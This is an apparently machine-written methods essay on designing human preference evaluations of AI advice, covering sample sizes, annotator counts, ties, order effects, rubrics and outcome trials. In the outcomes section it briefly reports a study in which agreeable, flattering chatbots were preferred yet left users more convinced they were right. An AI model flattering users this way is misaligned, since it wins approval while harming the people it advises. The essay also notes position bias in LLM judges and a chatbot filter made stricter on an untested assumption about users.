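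The prompt also needs enough context. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical answers, in which physicians mark whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made almost no difference (13.4%). Stating the tenant's country and the lease terms might therefore reduce disagreement. But this is only a correlation, and it explains about 3% of the variation. Conversations that lack context may also be graded on different criteria, such as whether the answer asked for more information, and physicians disagreed most about criteria of that kind.

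Definitions can also be too detailed. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers classifying television violence pursued agreement so intently that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime show. Their annotators agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, a practice round and a small pilot. After the pilot, the developer should find out whether annotators disagreed because the instructions were unclear, which is noise, or because the task draws on their own values, which is signal worth keeping.

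Their case study applies this advice to two filters that block unsuitable questions from reaching a workplace chatbot. The filters barely agreed (a kappa of 0.09 on 7,795 questions), and the stricter one flagged 988 questions that the other let through. Eighty people judged a sample of 50 of these questions, giving about 16 judgements per question. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, but most answers leaned the same way, and Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

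The participants judged whether each question called for a subjective or value-based response. Kraus and Kroll didn't ask them whether the chatbot should refuse to answer it, so the choice of filter rests on an assumption about what users want. Kraus and Kroll also show that samples of their 800 judgements resemble the full set more closely as the samples grow. That would happen with any dataset, so it isn't evidence that 800 judgements were enough. They didn't run a version without the training and the attention check, so the study illustrates their method but doesn't measure how much it helps.

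### Ties, strength and order

The annotation screen should let annotators say how strongly they prefer an answer and should offer "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" as separate options. Annotators who have no view can then choose "can't tell" instead of making one up.

Ai and colleagues kept ties in their analysis by using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. When A appears first, the chances of the three verdicts are in the ratio

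A wins : tie : B wins = a × d : t × √(a × b × d) : b

where a and b are the strengths of the two answers, t is the annotators' readiness to call a tie, and d is the advantage of appearing first. If order has no effect (d = 1) and the verdicts are 40% for A, 30% ties and 30% for B, then a is 4/3 of b and t is about 0.87. If d is 1.2 instead, A wins 43% of the time when it comes first and 37% when it comes second. Ai and colleagues didn't compare this design with one that forces a choice, so their study doesn't show that allowing ties improves the ranking.

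Randomising the order of the answers requires no extra annotation and has a predictable effect. Suppose the true win rate of A is 55%, but a fifth of annotators always click the first answer. If A always comes first, its measured win rate is 64%. With random order it is 54%, because position now helps both models equally. Randomising turns the bias into random error, which still pulls the result towards 50%. It is also essential for LLM judges. In *LLMAdBench*, even the most consistent of eight judges changed its verdict on which answer was better in 24% of comparisons when the answers swapped places.

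### How many comparisons

The developer wants a sample large enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true rate is 55%. Without ties or labelling errors, the number of comparisons is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, the 0.25 is the variance of a single near-even choice, and the 0.05 is the distance from 50%.

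If a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped, the measured win rate falls from 55% to 52.5%. The distance from 50% is half as large, so the developer needs four times as many comparisons to detect it as reliably. Collecting three labels per comparison reduces the error but costs more.

| Labelling plan | Measured win rate | Comparisons | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no errors | 55.0% | 784 | 784 |
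| One label, 25% flipped | 52.5% | 3,136 | 3,136 |
| Majority of three, 25% flipped | 53.4% | 1,659 | 4,977 |
| Average of three, 25% flipped | 52.5% | 1,568 | 4,704 |

Taking a majority vote of three labels per comparison requires about half as many comparisons as collecting one label for each, but 59% more labels in total. Averaging the three labels works slightly better than voting, because a vote counts a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict.

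In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a general version of this result for tests with right answers. With a large enough labelling budget, one label on each of many items gives the best chance of identifying the better of two models that sort items into two classes. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at smaller budgets. The result can fail if labelling errors favour the worse model, or if new items are expensive.

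The second exception matters for difficult professional work. In this example, averaging three labels becomes cheaper than using single labels once preparing a new comparison costs more than one label. Advice prompts from existing conversations cost little, so single labels are the cheaper choice there. The tasks in *GDPval* took a professional seven hours on average to complete, and grading a comparison took over an hour. If preparing a comparison cost five times as much as labelling it once, averaging three labels would cut the total cost by a third. *GDPval* reused its tasks, collecting nine comparisons per task for each model.

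The best evidence from real annotators comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and repeatedly drew smaller simulated studies from them. They checked how often a second study preserved all the significant differences found in the first. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend rating each item once and covering more items. They strongly recommend giving all the systems' translations of a text to the same person, so that a harsh rater doesn't penalise just one system. A side-by-side comparison does this automatically.

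Other research favours more labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 labels per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best split between the number of items and the number of labels per item depended on the measure. For a measure that compares whole distributions of labels, 1,000 labels in total were enough to find a significant difference when each item had 40 to 100. That leaves only 10 to 25 items, far too few to cover the advice that people ask for. Many labels per item therefore make sense if the developer wants to know whether a model reflects the spread of opinion on particular questions, but not if the developer wants to know which model people generally prefer.

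### How many annotators

The calculation above treats every label as independent, which is wrong if a few people supply them all. Suppose annotators differ in how often they favour A, with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 12 annotators, these differences alone give the win rate a standard error of 2.3 points, almost as large as the 2.5-point lead the developer hopes to detect. Adding prompts won't reduce this error, but using 200 annotators would cut it to about 0.6 points.

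The developer should therefore recruit about 200 people and give each about 16 comparisons. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, so that the fastest annotators don't dominate the result. They add that large differences between annotators or texts can weaken the benefit, so training still matters.

### Repeats and extra annotators

Collecting new comparisons is the efficient way to rank A and B, but it doesn't measure how often annotators are wrong. To estimate that, the developer could ask annotators to judge 400 of the comparisons again several days later, with the order re-randomised.

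Suppose two annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs. Under the random-error model, this implies that each errs 25% of the time. But if each annotator repeats their own choice 85% of the time, the implied random error rate is only 8%. Most of the disagreement would then come from stable differences between people, and better attention checks would do little to reduce it. If annotators repeat only 63% of their choices, unsettled judgements could account for all of the disagreement.

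Even experts may contradict their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In HealthBench, no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement there comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

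Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating a small subset of items when collecting preference data, and including reworded items to test for framing effects. They haven't tested how large the subset must be, or whether weighting annotators by the results would improve a reward model. Repeated items also won't show whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently, but interviews with a few of them could.

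To measure disagreement between people, the developer could have four more annotators judge 300 of the comparisons, giving five labels for each. A 3–2 split would not be enough to call an item contested, because if every annotator erred at random 25% of the time, 35% of items (about 105) would still split that way. There would be clear evidence of something beyond uniform random error only if well over 120 of the 300 items split 3–2.

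The report should give separate results for agreed and contested items. The developer can sort the items using three of the five labels and score them using the other two, so that no label is used for both. Borgohain and Mariathas also recommend separate reporting for HealthBench, but they haven't tested whether it leads developers to better decisions.

Publishing the individual labels takes very little effort once the developer has removed personal details. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows mathematically that a majority vote discards information that a model could learn from the separate labels. Publication also lets outsiders correct the analysis. OpenAI released 60,896 individual physician grades from HealthBench, which Borgohain and Mariathas needed to study where the disagreement came from.

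### A second protocol

Suppose people prefer A in 55% of side-by-side comparisons, but A gets the higher rating on only 49% of prompts when responses are rated separately. Collecting a million labels under each protocol would cut the margins of error to about a tenth of a point, but the six-point difference would remain.

The developer can look for such a difference by having annotators rate the two answers separately on a random subset of the prompts. The subset's required size depends on how often the protocols disagree. At the rates in the UCLA experiment, with half credit for ties, detecting a six-point shift with 80% power takes about 554 pairs, or 1,108 ratings. A subset of 100 pairs would have a margin of error of about ten points and could easily miss a shift of that size.

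The same person should rate both answers, with other tasks in between. Riley and colleagues also give a weak recommendation to adjust for harshness by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by their standard deviation. Having annotators repeat comparisons under the same protocol provides the baseline that the UCLA study lacked. If they change 35% of their verdicts when they repeat the same protocol, a 40% change between protocols is unremarkable.

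If the win rates differ, the developer should publish both. Which one to use as the headline figure depends on how people will use the models. Most users see one answer at a time, which is closer to the rating protocol, while someone choosing between two products is closer to the comparison protocol. The UCLA team ran both protocols in full, and using a smaller subset to save work is untested.

### Split-half reliability

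After collecting the labels, the developer can use split-half reliability to check whether the result would hold for a different selection of prompts. This requires no new data. Ai and colleagues applied the method to their four advertisement placements.

1. They randomly divided their 258 conversations into two halves.
2. In each half, they used the annotators' choices to calculate a score for each placement.
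3. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of four scores, r.
4. Each half contains only half the data, which makes its scores less reliable than those from the full set. They corrected for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.974.
5. They repeated the procedure with 100 random splits.

For overall preference, reliability was 0.975 when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it didn't. These figures describe the averages, not the individual judgements. The model that best predicted individual judgements, which Ai and colleagues had trained on their annotators' choices, was right only 51% of the time with the "sponsored" label and 56% without it. Guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

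A correlation between two sets of four scores can also be high because of one obvious difference among the four. Annotators disliked advertisements at the front, which scored 0.132 without the "sponsored" label, compared with the 0.25 that equal popularity would give. Any half of the data would probably show the same dislike.

The split was also by conversation, so the same 12 annotators contributed to both halves. All were university students or researchers. If they shared a taste that most users don't have, it would appear in both halves and raise the reliability. Splitting by annotator would test whether the result depends on who judged. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proposes a measure of whether rankings stay the same when evaluators draw different subsets of annotators. With only models A and B, the developer has no set of scores to correlate, but can compare A's win rate between two groups of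 100 annotators.

Neither split tests validity. If every annotator mistakes confidence for accuracy, A can win in both halves by being confidently wrong. In *LLMAdBench*, the LLM judge Claude Opus 4.6 scored end placement at 0.846 when the advertisement was labelled "sponsored", while people scored it at 0.364. A preference that strong would probably produce excellent split-half reliability.

### Rubrics and experts

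A rubric replaces the overall preference with a list of specific criteria. For the tenant, the criteria might be that the answer recommends an itemised bill, states the legal deadline and doesn't invent a law. Annotators can agree almost perfectly on criteria like these. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time on criteria limited to objective checks, such as whether a computed value was correct.

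Agreement is much lower when the criteria require judgement.

| Test | What graders judged | Agreement between people | Agreement of automated grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Objective criteria, pass or fail | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work was better | 71% | 66% |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer met a criterion | macro F1 0.67 | macro F1 0.70 |
| MedHELM | Quality of medical answers | intraclass correlation 0.43 | intraclass correlation 0.47 |

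The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The HealthBench figures come from *MeditronFO* (2026), which used the open model Gemma-4-31B as the grader. Macro F1 averages performance on the "met" and "not met" verdicts, so the more common verdict doesn't dominate. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 for OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, nearly matching OpenAI's own 0.709. The figures for MedHELM, another medical benchmark, come from the summary in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026).

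Physicians in HealthBench agreed on about 77.5% of cases, but they marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. Automated graders that agree with physicians slightly more often than other physicians do don't necessarily have better judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the similar result in MedHELM to the models' greater self-consistency.

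The choice of grader also affects the scores. On the part of HealthBench with criteria that physicians had agreed on, *MeditronFO* reports a score 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published score for the same model, and attributes the difference to the grader. A developer should therefore use the same grader for A and B.

Rubrics move much of the judgement to whoever writes them. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts who wrote rubrics independently produced about 11 criteria each, but their lists differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Only 46.7% of pairs of expert scores were within ten percentage points of each other. The weights can also change which answer wins. The tenant's short answer wins if an itemised bill earns five points and sympathy three, but reversing those weights makes the sympathetic answer win.

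Experts can catch legal or medical errors that ordinary annotators miss, but they still have to judge how much each error matters. They are also expensive. At an hour each, 3,136 comparisons would take one expert about a year and a half, and comparisons in *GDPval* took more than an hour each. A better plan is to have experts check a random sample for factual errors and to ask users which of the error-free answers they prefer.

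### Outcomes and behaviour

The developer could also find out what happens to people who follow the advice, which can reveal problems that preference votes miss. According to Stanford University (2026), a study in *Science* found that people preferred agreeable chatbots even though the chatbots left them less empathetic and more convinced that they were right.

Other trials have found that people can like advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Three quarters of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a model designed to seek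 a relationship with the user improved people's mood at first but produced no lasting gain in psychosocial health.

Behaviour doesn't always identify the better adviser, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants considered AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but donated similar amounts with an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. This suggests that trust in an adviser is a poor guide to its influence. It doesn't establish whether the advice was good, because there was no correct donation.

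Someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome. MIT Sloan describes a test of AI financial advice that simulated people following it from age 22 to 89. To get a benchmark for good decisions, the researchers first had to model how incomes, investments and taxes develop. Even in a deposit dispute, a tenant who recovers the full deposit after six months of stress may be worse off than one who accepts a smaller sum immediately.

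Outcome trials also need many people. If 50% of tenants recover their deposits with B's advice and 55% with A's, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,560 tenants in each group. Their advantage is that real users ask their own questions. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that models which did well on medical benchmarks faltered with real users, who often didn't know what information to provide. Annotators who read finished answers to well-written prompts would miss this problem.

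### The full design and its cost

The main evaluation uses 3,136 labels, and the repeats, the extra annotators and the second protocol add 2,708, for a total of 5,844. The labels would cost around $2,300 at the rate Kraus and Kroll paid, about 40 cents per judgement, but probably more in practice because comparing two long answers takes longer than their task did. A developer who can't afford the full design could run the diagnostics once and reuse the error estimates for similar models and prompts, as long as the annotators and the protocol stay the same.

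| Source of inconsistency | Diagnostic | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and unsettled choices | Repeat 400 comparisons after several days | Clearer task, more new comparisons | 400 labels |
| Different preferences | Five annotators on 300 comparisons | Report contested items and the spread of opinion | 1,200 extra labels |
| Different readings of the question | Pilot and interviews | Narrower questions, more context in prompts | Staff time, longer sessions |
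| Order of the answers | Compare win rates in each position | Randomise the order | Almost nothing |
| Protocol | Separate ratings on 554 pairs | Report both results | 1,108 ratings |
| Too few annotators | Compare two halves of the panel | More people, equal workloads | Recruitment and training |
| Bias that annotators share | Expert fact-checks or an outcome trial | Report errors and outcomes beside preferences | An hour or more per expert check, or about 3,100 trial participants |
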